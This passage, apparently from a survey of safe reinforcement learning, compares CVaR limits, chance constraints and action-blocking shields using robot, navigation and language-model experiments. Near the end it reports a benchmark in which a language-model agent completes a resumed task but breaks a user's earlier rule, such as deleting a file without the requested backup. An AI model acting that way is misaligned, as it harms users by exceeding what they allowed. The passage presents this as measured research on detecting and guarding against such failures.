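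Chow and colleagues use the reweighting to show that CVaR protects against errors in a simulator. They let an adversary multiply the transition probabilities at every step, as long as the product of the multipliers along any episode is at most $1/\alpha$. The highest expected cost the adversary can cause is again the CVaR. So if a policy has a CVaR of at most 25 at level 0.1, its expected cost is at most 25 even if bad episodes are up to ten times as likely as in the simulator. But Godbout and Durand (2025) point out in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that multiplying probabilities has no effect on events whose probability is zero. If the simulator can't produce a crash, CVaR doesn't account for crashes at any level.

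### What the limit guarantees

If the CVaR at level $\alpha$ is at most $d$, then fewer than a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes have a cost above $d$. Otherwise, every episode in the worst fraction $\alpha$ would have a cost above $d$, and so their average, which is the CVaR, would also exceed $d$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $d = 25$, at least nine episodes in ten have a cost of 25 or less. An expected-cost limit of 25 guarantees much less, since almost every episode could have a cost slightly above 25 if a few had a cost of zero.

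Inside the worst fraction, though, CVaR is still an average. Suppose a catastrophe has probability $p$ below $\alpha$ and a cost of $L$, and nothing else costs anything. The worst fraction $\alpha$ then consists of the catastrophes and some free episodes, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{pL}{\alpha}.$$

When a rare catastrophe is the only source of cost, limiting CVaR to $d$ is the same as limiting expected cost to $\alpha d$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a CVaR limit of 25 and a catastrophe probability $p$ of one in a million, the policy passes unless the catastrophe's cost $L$ exceeds 2.5 million. An expected-cost limit of 25 would allow $L$ to reach 25 million, so the CVaR limit is only ten times stricter.

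The reduction is also tenfold in the energy grid example. At about 500 units per catastrophe, an expected-cost budget of 25 allows a catastrophe in one of every 20 episodes, while a CVaR budget of 25 at level 0.1 allows one in every 200. The CVaR budget rules out the learned policy, whose worst tenth of episodes all end in catastrophe and cost 500 each. But the rate it allows is still far above the reference policy's rate of one in a billion.

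Ordinary harms can use up part of the budget, as they can with expected cost. If the worst tenth of episodes would have a cost of 24 each without any catastrophe, the constraint allows a one-in-a-million catastrophe as long as $L$ is below about 100,000. This limit is stricter than 2.5 million only because the vases the robot knocks over use up part of the budget.

A designer can also choose a much smaller $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, the same catastrophe fills the whole tail, and the policy fails if $L$ is above 25. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, CVaR approaches the largest cost that can occur. But at $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, training would have to rely on one episode in a million. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) notes that estimates of the CVaR gradient, the direction in which to change the policy, can become noisier in proportion to $1/\alpha$. This is probably why the experiments below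 use levels of 0.05 or more.

### Why the agent may need to remember past costs

Whether an episode belongs to the worst fraction depends on its total cost, so the best action can depend on how much cost the agent has already incurred. Suppose the tail begins at 25, and the agent reaches a junction where one route costs 10 for certain and the other costs 20 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. If the agent has incurred 10 so far, the certain route is better, because it keeps the total at 20, while the gamble has a 40% chance of exceeding 25 by 5. If the agent has already incurred 25, the gamble is better, because it adds 8 to the excess on average, while the certain route adds 10. A policy based only on the current junction can't make the better choice in both cases.

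The standard fix is to add the running cost to the state. Chow and colleagues proposed tracking a changing risk level instead, which is easier to compute with because it always lies between 0 and 1. Hau and colleagues found in 2023 that this method can return a suboptimal policy. Godbout and Durand explain that this happens because the method can estimate a policy's CVaR to be better than it is. They also prove that in some environments no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting risk level.

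### Estimating the tail from its spread

Training also requires an estimate of the tail, which is easy to get by assuming a shape for the cost distribution. *TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2022) motivates CVaR with two policies that have the same mean cost but different variances. The more variable one fails more often, even though both satisfy the same limit on mean cost. Kim and Oh's algorithm, which extends CPO, assumes that an episode's total discounted cost follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. At level 0.1, the CVaR is then about $\mu + 1.755\,\sigma$. They report that the algorithm met its constraints in simulated navigation and on a real wheeled robot, with 1.93 times the performance of the methods they compared it with.

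The formula assumes that costs are normally distributed. Rare catastrophes violate this assumption, so the formula can underestimate or overestimate CVaR. In Tetteh and Fleming's example of ten bad episodes in a hundred, it gives about 63 when the true CVaR is 100. For a one-in-a-million catastrophe with a cost of 2.5 million, it gives about 4,400 when the true value is 25, because variance depends on the square of the cost. This overestimate could be useful, but only if the variance estimate includes the catastrophe. If no sampled episode contains one, the estimated variance is zero. The method also discounts costs, so a late catastrophe counts for little however the tail is computed.

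### Tails of standard algorithms

Tetteh and Fleming measured the size of the cost tails of ordinary safe-learning algorithms. They trained five algorithms that limit expected cost on navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. Three of them, SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, add a learned cost penalty to a standard algorithm. The other two, CPO and FOCOPS, build the cost limit into each policy update. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the cost budget was 25. After training, they ran each final policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout, and averaged the costs of the ten worst episodes. The table gives averages over one to four training runs.

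| Algorithm | Task | Return | Mean cost | Average cost of worst 10% | Multiple of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
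| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

No policy came close to being safe in the tail, and only CPO was safe on average. Its mean cost of 19 met the budget, but the worst tenth of its episodes accounted for almost three quarters of that cost. The policies in the other eight rows also exceeded the mean budget, so their results mainly show that the algorithms failed to do what they were designed to do.

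Hou and colleagues trained seven methods on five tasks, with a cost that combined a small penalty for large movements and an occasional spike. They found that in 18 of 175 runs, the final policy's mean cost was within the budget but its CVaR at level 0.05 was above it. They tested each policy on only 20 episodes, so this CVaR is the cost of its worst episode.

### Tightening the constraint

Tetteh and Fleming next tried to bring the tail within budget using stronger constraints. They made 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, with four families of methods:

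- In 13 runs, a network predicted whether a violation lay ahead. Some versions used these predictions in a cost penalty, and others let the agent pursue reward only where the network predicted that it could stay safe.
- In 4 runs, the agent could see how much of its budget was left, which is one way to supply the memory that CVaR requires. Once it had overspent, a penalty replaced its reward.
- In 12 runs, the cost penalty depended on the tail of the ten most recent training episodes. When the tail measure was CVaR at level 0.1, it came down to the single worst of those ten.
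- In 9 runs, a network predicted 32 quantiles of future cost for each state and action, and the agent paid for the highest ones.

With all four methods, the agents stopped performing the task before they became safe. As the penalty grew, return fell towards zero, while the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130 on PointGoal1 and often rose. On PointButton1 it stayed between 200 and 420. Each configuration had only one training run, but the result is fairly convincing because such different methods all failed.

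The results were much better on locomotion tasks, in which a simulated body must move without exceeding a speed limit and incurs a cost of 1 for each step above it. Tetteh and Fleming tested their method, OQ-SAC, which uses a quantile network like the one above, explores more optimistically and has a fixed cost penalty chosen for each task. Each cell below gives the return, followed by the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes.

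| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (locomotion) | 2,868 / 0 | 3,255 / 597 | 3,146 / 581 |
| Hopper (locomotion) | 877 / 1.0 | 1,164 / 97 | 517 / 18 |
| Ant (locomotion) | 2,656 / 0.9 | 2,909 / 6.1 | 171 / 15 |
| Walker2d (locomotion) | 1,617 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 6.8 | 551 / 54 |
| PointGoal2 (navigation) | 4.6 / 358 | −0.2 / 475 | 5.5 / 297 |
| PointButton1 (navigation) | 1.2 / 397 | −2.6 / 245 | 7.0 / 242 |
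| CarButton1 (navigation) | −0.7 / 468 | −0.3 / 331 | 4.0 / 419 |
| PointPush1 (navigation) | −0.1 / 204 | 0.0 / 76 | 0.6 / 396 |

OQ-SAC kept the tail within budget in every run on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and in four of five runs on Walker2d. On HalfCheetah it had no violations and gave up about a tenth of the return. But this success doesn't seem to come from CVaR. A version of OQ-SAC that penalized mean cost instead of tail cost was also safe in every run on HalfCheetah and Hopper, the two tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tried it. SAC-Lagrangian also reached a safe tail on both tasks when they trained it to an expected-cost budget of 5 or 10 instead of 25, although they did only one training run per setting.

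Their explanation is that an algorithm can control the tail when it can find episodes that are both safe and rewarding, and can produce them reliably. In 200 test episodes, OQ-SAC stayed within budget 100% of the time on HalfCheetah and 99.5% of the time on Walker2d, with high returns. On PointButton1, only 7% of its episodes were within budget, and on PointGoal2, the safe episodes received almost no reward. The explanation fits these results, but every task with a safe tail was a locomotion task and every task without one was a navigation task, so some other difference between the two groups could be responsible. For example, a runner largely controls its own speed, while a navigating robot faces a new arrangement of hazards in every episode.

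To test the idea within one task, they trained OQ-SAC once on PointGoal1 with each of several numbers of hazards. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the tail cost rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With sixteen hazards, the return fell to 6.8 and the tail cost reached 397. The run with two hazards didn't fit this pattern. Its return was slightly negative and its tail cost was 116, although 94% of its episodes were within budget. The tail cost was unsafe in every setting, so the test can't show at what number of hazards it becomes possible to control.

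The tail in these benchmarks also consists of accumulated minor violations rather than catastrophes. A cost of 139 is a sum of such violations, and the worst navigation episodes typically built up their costs over much of the episode. OQ-SAC's perfect score on HalfCheetah is evidence only about ordinary speeding. A score from 100 episodes is not evidence about one-in-a-million events, because the test has only about a 0.01% chance of including one. Even a policy that destroyed something irreplaceable once in every thousand episodes would have about a 90% chance of getting through the test without doing so.

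### Methods that avoid fitting the tail

In *SteinGate*, Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue that estimates of rare events are too unstable to train on, because every policy update changes the distribution and few samples fall in the tail. Their method instead compares the costs of recent episodes with a reference distribution that the designer considers acceptable. If the two are close enough, the next update improves reward. If they aren't, the update ignores reward and only reduces cost.

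On PointGoal1, where Tetteh and Fleming's methods failed, 98.7% of SteinGate's episodes stayed within a budget of 25 during the last fifth of training, compared with 25.8% of CPO's. SteinGate's safe episodes had an average return of 9.8, while CPO's had 19.2. EVO, which fits a statistical model of extreme costs, was equally safe but earned only 3.7. Chemingui and colleagues trained for ten million steps, ten times as many as Tetteh and Fleming, which may account for some of the difference. In both papers, however, safety on this task required giving up a lot of reward.

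If 1.3% of episodes exceed the budget and cost 200 each, the CVaR at level 0.1 is at least 26, which fails Tetteh and Fleming's test. SteinGate, by contrast, treats every episode over budget as equally bad, whether it costs 26 or 2.6 million. It is therefore closer to a limit on the probability of exceeding the budget than to a limit on the size of the excess.

Another method, BCPPO, could help with events missing from the data. Hou and colleagues train five networks to predict cost and penalize actions on which the networks disagree. Disagreement identified a region of the training data better when they retrained the networks without that region than when they removed the same amount of data at random. CVaR can't give this kind of warning because it depends only on costs that occur. But the networks can all be wrong in the same way, and the penalty disappears when the cost multiplier falls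 to zero, which can happen when the policy stays comfortably within its mean budget. On the Ant task, the multiplier was above zero in only 0.1% of the recorded updates. Hou and colleagues state that the method provides no safety guarantee.

### Language models

Averages can hide even more harm in language-model training than in the robot tasks, where costs are never negative and a safe episode can at best add nothing to the total. A learned harm score for text can be negative, so very safe responses can cancel out harmful ones. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, give this as a reason to train on CVaR instead. They train one model that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so a user can ask for more or less caution, whereas earlier methods needed a separate model for each $\alpha$. A second network predicts where the tail begins for each prompt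 and $\alpha$, for use in the threshold formula for CVaR.

Their main experiments use a small model with 70 million parameters. On a task about avoiding harmful answers, they averaged the harmlessness scores of the worst 20% of responses. The original model scored −2.8. An earlier CVaR method scored 5.6 when trained at $\alpha = 0.9$ and 8.5 when trained at $\alpha = 0.1$, and the adjustable model also scored 8.5. The model trained at 0.1 also did better than the one trained at 0.9 when averaged over the worst 80% of responses, so caution did not reduce performance on this task. On a film-review task, where the aim was positive sentiment, the model trained at 0.1 did worse over the worst 80%, scoring 0.79 against 0.89, although results varied a lot between runs.

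The smallest level they trained on was 0.1, and a smaller one would not fix a more basic problem with the objective. It takes the worst fraction of responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt}}\Big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\text{reward of a response to that prompt}\big)\Big],$$

where the worst responses are now those with the lowest reward. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 leads the model to give a catastrophic answer every time. That prompt has a terrible score at every $\alpha$, but it makes up only a ten-thousandth of the total. The rare state has become a rare prompt, and the objective is again an average over it.

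Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, pool prompts and responses into a single cost distribution, which avoids this. They start from a much stronger condition than a limit on CVaR, called first-order stochastic dominance. For every cost $x$, the learned policy must be no more likely than the reference policy to exceed $x$:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(C > x) \le \Pr\nolimits_{\text{ref}}(C > x) \quad \text{for all } x.$$

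If a catastrophe is worse than any other outcome, the condition implies that $p \le q$. The grid agent could then cause a catastrophe at most once in a billion episodes, and nobody would need to know $q$ or choose a penalty for catastrophes. None of the limits on divergence guarantees this unless the limit is close to zero.

Training doesn't enforce this condition, however. Let $Q_\pi(u)$ be the cost that a fraction $u$ of the learned policy's responses stay within, and $Q_{\text{ref}}(u)$ the same for the reference policy. Chittepu and colleagues require

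$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(u) - Q_\pi(u)\big)^+ du \;\ge\; \kappa,$$

where $w$ sets how much each part of the distribution counts. Equal weights spread the attention evenly. A weight of $1/\alpha$ on the worst fraction $\alpha$ and zero elsewhere corresponds to CVaR. The integral adds up the places where the learned policy is cheaper and ignores those where it is more costly. With equal weights and their $\kappa$ of 10, a model that lowers costs by 11 units across the best 99% of responses meets the constraint whatever happens in the remaining 1%. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold in full only if the learned policy is nowhere worse than the reference, and they report that such violations typically approach zero by the end of training. Samples can support this for the bulk of the distribution but hardly for its last millionth.

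They tested the method on a model with 3 billion parameters and compared it with Safe RLHF, which limits the expected harm score. According to the learned cost model, 55% of responses were safe before this training, 93% after Safe RLHF and 97% with the CVaR weighting. Weighting the whole distribution equally gave 92%, no better than limiting the mean, so the gain came from emphasizing the worst part. As expected, the CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF and a lower tail cost. It was also less helpful according to the reward model, but several gentler weightings reached 95% or 96% safe responses with no clear loss of helpfulness.

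The advantage was smaller on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. Another language model judged which of two responses was less harmful. The CVaR version beat Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts, lost on 24.9% and tied on the rest. That gap is smaller than the variation between training runs. A weighting that rises exponentially towards the worst responses did better, winning on 28.0% of prompts and losing on 19.9%.

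Even the best version gave an unsafe response about 3% of the time, so these methods are still reducing fairly common harms. To go much further into the tail, training would need more samples of the rare outputs. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that one could estimate CVaR by sampling only outputs whose reward is below a threshold. A sampler that found such outputs efficiently would make much smaller values of $\alpha$ practical, provided that the reward model assigns low reward to catastrophic outputs.

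## The case for limiting the probability of catastrophe

A CVaR limit depends on how often a catastrophe happens and on how much it costs. A chance constraint depends only on how often it happens. For a set $B$ of catastrophic states and an episode that runs from step 0 to step $T$, it requires

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t \in B \text{ for some } t \le T) \le \delta.$$

The left-hand side is $p$, so the constraint is $p \le \delta$. Nobody has to choose a numerical penalty for the catastrophe, and a policy can't compensate for a higher $p$ by doing well in other episodes. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with the usual limits on cumulative cost, which can allow a violation in every episode.

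In the energy-grid example, a limit of 0.001 rules out the learned policy, whose $p$ is 0.1. It still allows an agent to take the destructive action in 1% of its visits to the critical state, and an agent that gains reward from the action will take it as often as the limit allows. The designer therefore has to choose a $\delta$ that they would accept as the probability of catastrophe. An expected-cost limit gives the same guarantee if it assigns a cost of 1 to the first entry and doesn't discount, so the main advantage of a chance constraint is that it rules out pooling and discounting.

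### Limits per episode and limits per step

*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of chance constraint. A joint, or mission-wide, constraint limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state anywhere on the path, as above. A stagewise constraint limits only the probability that the next state is unsafe, given the current one.

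A stagewise limit can sound strict and still permit a lot. If an agent has a 0.001 chance of failure at each of 1,000 independent steps, its chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

To keep the risk for the whole episode at 0.001, the risk per step has to be about one in a million.

When danger is concentrated in a few states, however, the stagewise limit can be stricter than the joint limit. In the grid example, a stagewise limit of 0.001 allows the destructive action in at most 0.1% of visits to the critical state. That makes $p$ at most 0.0001, a tenth of what a joint limit of 0.001 allows.

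One formulation in the survey by Wachi and colleagues limits the expected cost at each step, averaged over all episodes, regardless of the current state. With a cost of 1 in catastrophic states, this limits the probability of being in such a state at that step. If the states are absorbing, the limit at the last step also limits the probability of entering one at any point in the episode, because the agent can't leave.

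### Dividing the permitted risk

Joint constraints are hard to optimize because they depend on the whole path. Engineers have traditionally replaced them with limits on each step, using the same inequality that links expected visits to the probability of catastrophe, known as Boole's inequality or the union bound. If the probability of being unsafe at step $t$ is at most $\delta_t$, the joint constraint holds whenever

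$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \delta_t \le \delta.$$

The simplest choice is to give every step the same share, $\delta/(T+1)$.

When risks are small and independent, the union bound only slightly overestimates the probability of failure. A thousand risks of one in a million add up to 0.001, and the true probability of at least one failure is 0.0009995. The bound becomes too cautious when failures at different steps tend to occur together. If one gust of wind keeps a drone in a forbidden zone for 50 steps, the sum counts that gust 50 times. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) gives this dependence as the reason its union-bound baseline is conservative. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) compares the bound with an exact method in a simulated plane where the lowest-cost states are unsafe, and also finds the bound conservative.

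Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward this caution can cost. Suppose that the policy class can represent every policy, and that the designer limits only the sum of the per-step probabilities to $\delta$, without fixing each step's share. The best reward then falls short of the best reward under the joint constraint by at most

$$\lambda\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1},$$

where $\lambda$ is the reward that the agent could gain per unit of extra time in unsafe states, measured as a share of the episode. In the grid example, a destructive action that adds $g$ to the reward puts the agent in the catastrophic state for half the episode, so $\lambda$ is about $2g$. The loss is then at most about $2g\delta$, and the actual loss is about $g\delta$. All of that is reward for destroying the grid, so here the extra caution costs nothing of value.

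Giving every step an equal share is more cautious still, because it reserves risk for steps that carry none. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) describes risk allocation, a method Ono and Williams introduced in 2008 that optimizes how to divide the permitted risk between steps. Suppose a drone flies for 1,000 steps and passes near an obstacle in only ten of them. With a joint limit of one in 1,000, an equal split allows a risk of one in a million at each of the ten, while risk allocation can allow one in 10,000, which permits a shorter route. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses the same kind of division. The gain in performance comes from taking more risk, though. The drone's total risk rises from at most one in 100,000 to as much as one in 1,000.

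### Training on the probability itself

Cordiano and colleagues avoid the union bound by counting only the first violation. They add two yes-or-no variables to the state, one recording whether the path has been safe so far and the other marking the first violation. Lagrangian methods can then handle the joint constraint as an expected cost, even for events that an agent can recover from and repeat.

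Another approach is to work out directly how the probability changes with the policy's parameters $\theta$. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first explicit formula:

$$\nabla_\theta \Pr(\text{safe episode}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[G \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here $G$ is 1 if every step of the episode is safe and 0 otherwise. An update based on this formula makes the actions in safe episodes more likely. Unsafe episodes contribute nothing to it, so a policy that nearly always fails hardly improves. But when catastrophes are rare, almost every episode has $G = 1$, and the update reinforces whatever the agent happened to do. These random changes cancel only over a huge number of episodes.

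The 2023 paper by Chen and colleagues replaces $G$ with a separate weight for each action. The weight is zero if a violation has already occurred, and otherwise it is the estimated probability of staying safe for the rest of the episode. The agent can then learn from the safe part of an episode that later fails, and the estimates should be less noisy. But the network that estimates this probability would have to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from no risk.

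*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) trains on violations instead, then tests the finished policy on fresh episodes. It accepts the policy only if an upper confidence bound on the violation probability is within the limit, and otherwise returns "unresolved". This guards against accepting a policy that looked safe during training only by luck. However, the method counts violations only up to a fixed step, and very small limits require a great many test episodes.

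### Robot experiments

In their robot experiments, Mestres and colleagues used the smoothed union-bound cost described earlier, because training on the exact yes-or-no event tended to stall. Their algorithm first computes an ordinary PPO update. If that update would violate a safety condition, the algorithm replaces it with a nearby update that meets the condition. All episodes lasted ten seconds.

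| Task | Safety requirement | Permitted violation probability per episode | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | Base at least 0.67 m high, limited tilt, pressure centred within the feet | 10% | 520 million |
| Humanoid squatting | Base at least 0.4 m high | 10% | 590 million |
| Humanoid crawling | Base and head at most 0.2 m high | 10% | 790 million |
| Drone flight | At least 0.1 m from obstacles and the arena's edge | 5% | 790 million |

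Over five training runs, the method produced fewer violations than plain PPO on all four tasks. Rewards were comparable for walking and drone flight. On squatting, it was safer than CPO and earned more reward, and it was safer than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and earned a similar reward. The trained policies then controlled a real Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone without further training. The drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside its arena.

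These are good practical results, but the theory does little to support them. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, the paper's guarantee rules nothing out for the drone's 1,000-step episodes, as in the grid example. It also rules nothing out for the humanoid's 500-step episodes, because the violation probability it allows is about 30 times the stated 10%, which is more than 100%. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed, and that they used fewer episodes per update than their proofs require. To keep every policy's violation probability within one in a million of the limit, with 99% confidence at each update, the proof would require at least 12 trillion episodes per update.

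### Bounding the probability with the mean and variance

A yes-or-no event gives a sparse training signal, whereas the mean and variance of an episode's cost use every episode that costs anything. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use them to limit the probability that an episode's cost $C$ exceeds a budget $d$. If the cost has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, Cantelli's inequality states that

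$$\Pr(C \ge d) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (d-\mu)^2} \quad \text{for } \mu < d.$$

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most $\delta$ and rearranging gives

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{\delta} - 1} \;\le\; d.$$

This holds for any cost distribution with a finite variance, and no bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter. But it requires a large margin. For $\delta = 0.02$, the mean has to be seven standard deviations below the budget, compared with about two for a normal distribution. For a limit of one in a million, it has to be 1,000 standard deviations below, compared with fewer than five. Any policy that meets this condition also meets the CVaR limit with the same $\delta$ and $d$, and therefore the chance constraint.

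Tangri and Calliess set a limit of 2% and tested their algorithm, Canary, on three tasks: a walking robot with a battery budget, a navigation task with hazards, and a small frozen lake with icy tiles to avoid. The table shows the violation probability, then the return, both averaged over the second half of training in 30 runs.

| Method | Walking | Navigation | Frozen lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2% / 81 | 1.1% / 4.0 | 1.6% / 0.67 |
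| CPO with a yes-or-no cost | 3.0% / 203 | 6.0% / 12.1 | 4.1% / 0.96 |
| CPO with a CVaR limit | 3.8% / 123 | 1.5% / 6.4 | 2.0% / 0.93 |
| PPO with a CVaR limit | 4.8% / 48 | 4.5% / 7.3 | 35.4% / 1.0 |
| PPO, no constraint | 69.4% / 1,321 | 51.2% / 69.0 | 30.8% / 1.0 |

Canary met the limit in every run on the walking task and in 87% of runs on the other two. CPO with a CVaR limit met it in 0%, 87% and 53% of runs. Canary's more cautious behavior reduced its reward, most clearly on navigation, where it earned 4.0 while the CVaR version, which also averaged under 2%, earned 6.4. When the researchers varied the limit on the frozen lake, violations settled between a quarter and a half of what each limit allowed.

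On walking and navigation, however, no run satisfied the Cantelli condition. The typical mean cost was only 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations below the budget, so the inequality guarantees only that violation rates are at most about 2.6% and 3.8%, not 2%. The measured rates were lower, but the guarantee doesn't explain why. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance would predict violations roughly once in a billion and once in ten million episodes. The measured rates were about two million and 30,000 times higher, which is strong evidence against assuming that costs are normally distributed.

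Canary's more stable estimates also depend on frequent costs. With $N$ sampled episodes, the variance of the yes-or-no estimate divided by its squared mean scales as $1/(pN)$. For Canary, this ratio scales as $1/(fN)$, where $f$ is the share of episodes with any cost. If catastrophes are the only source of cost, $f$ equals $p$ and the advantage disappears. A designer can sometimes add costs for near misses, such as flying close to a wall. The grid example has no near misses to penalize, because the agent behaves normally until it takes the destructive action.

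### Events of unequal severity

A chance constraint treats all events in its set alike. This is a serious weakness when the event is exceeding a cost budget, as in SteinGate, because the constraint ignores the size of the excess. It matters much less when the set contains only catastrophes, since the designer wants to prevent all of them. Catastrophes still differ in scale, but a designer can limit the probability of losing any grid to one in a million and the probability of losing several to one in a billion.

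A single limit also provides no protection after the first violation. Cordiano and colleagues show that the optimal policy then pursues only performance, because the episode already counts as a failure. If an agent manages two grids and has destroyed one, the constraint gives it no reason to spare the other. Separate limits for each grid would help, as would a rule that stops the agent after any violation.

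### Risk over a whole deployment

A harder objection is that risk adds up over episodes, and a limit per episode doesn't limit how many there are. At a risk of one in a million per episode, a million independent episodes have about a 63% chance of including at least one catastrophe. Keeping that chance to 1% requires a limit of about one in 100 million per episode. If the episodes instead share a flaw that makes many of them fail together, the expected number of catastrophes at the one-in-a-million risk is still one, but the chance of at least one is lower, and more catastrophes happen when the flaw shows up.

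A policy right at the drone's limit of 5% per ten-second episode would have a 26% chance of at least one violation in each minute of independent episodes, and would almost certainly have one within an hour. Because risk accumulates this quickly, it makes more sense for an irreversible harm to treat the whole deployment as one episode when setting $\delta$.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, give a condition under which long-run failure is certain. Let $h_k$ be the probability of a violation at the agent's $k$th opportunity to cause one, given its full history and that it has been safe so far. If $h_k$ is always at least $\varepsilon_k$, then

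$$\Pr(\text{safe after } n \text{ opportunities}) \;\le\; \prod_{k=1}^{n}(1-\varepsilon_k) \;\le\; \exp\Big(-\sum_{k=1}^{n}\varepsilon_k\Big).$$

If the sum grows without limit, the probability of staying safe falls to zero. This holds even if the opportunities aren't independent, because $h_k$ takes the past into account. Any constant positive risk, however small, makes the sum grow without limit.

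An agent whose risk of failure is always positive may still never fail if that risk shrinks fast enough. With independent risks of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, it has about a 29% chance of never failing. Cordiano and colleagues describe a physical case in which a controller steers a system towards a safe target, and the system's expected squared distance from the target shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The risk of crossing the safety boundary then shrinks too, so a limit on the probability of ever crossing it can be met. A fixed policy that keeps facing new tasks from the same mix has no such tendency towards lower risk.

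Failure can be certain in the long run but still too distant to matter. If the risk at the $k$th opportunity is $1/(1000k)$, the agent will eventually fail, but it has a 97% chance of surviving a trillion opportunities. For a real deployment, the total risk over its expected lifetime is a more useful measure than the limit at infinity.

Shen and colleagues also measured how often language-model agents break a safety rule that a user stated much earlier. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete a file but back it up first. After a long, harmless conversation about other things, the user asks the agent to resume the task without repeating the rule. Across 103 such scenarios, with five runs each, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 12.4% of runs. In 11.5% of matched pairs, it did so even though it had completed the same task safely when the user repeated the rule.

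If every resumed task carried a 12.4% risk of a violation, ten of them would give a 73% chance of at least one. The benchmark doesn't show that the risk is constant, since its failures may come from a few difficult scenarios that many users never encounter. When the researchers added a guard that restores old rules and checks actions before they run, GPT-5.5 had no violations in 515 runs. If runs were independent and the remaining risk were 0.5% per run, there would be about an 8% chance of no violations in 515 runs, and a 99% chance of at least one in the next 1,000.

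## The case for blocking unsafe actions

The guard that Shen and colleagues added to GPT-5.5 checked each action before it ran. A shield does this with a model of the environment, so it can also stop an action whose harm would come many steps later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading towards a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge.

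### From a local check to a global guarantee

Building a shield takes three steps:

1. Write down what must never happen. Alshiekh and colleagues use temporal logic, a formal language for sequences of events. It can express a simple limit on the water level in a tank, or a rule that a valve must stay open for three seconds after it opens.
2. Model the parts of the environment that matter for this rule. The model can be coarse and needs no exact probabilities, but it has to include everything the real environment might do.
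3. Compute the states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does.

The third step works backwards from the set $B$ of catastrophic states. Start with all other states, and repeatedly remove any state in which every action might lead out of the set:

$$W_0 = S \setminus B, \qquad W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{some action has all its possible next states in } W_k \,\}.$$

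With finitely many states, the process stops at a final set $W$. (Control theorists call such a set a viability kernel.)

Suppose a car's speed is the number of cells it moves per step, and it can change its speed by one before each move. At speed 4 it needs 6 cells to stop, because it moves 3, then 2, then 1. If the cliff is only 5 cells away, the car is still on the road but can no longer stop in time. The computation removes this state in the third round.

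While the agent runs, the shield allows an action only if every state it could lead to is in $W$. The shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions before each choice, or replace a forbidden action after the agent has chosen it.

This local check is enough to prevent catastrophe altogether. Every state in $W$ has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action keeps the agent in $W$. By induction, an agent that starts in $W$ never reaches $B$. The proof doesn't depend on how often the agent visits a state, what policy it follows or how well it has learned, so the guarantee also covers random exploration at the start of training.

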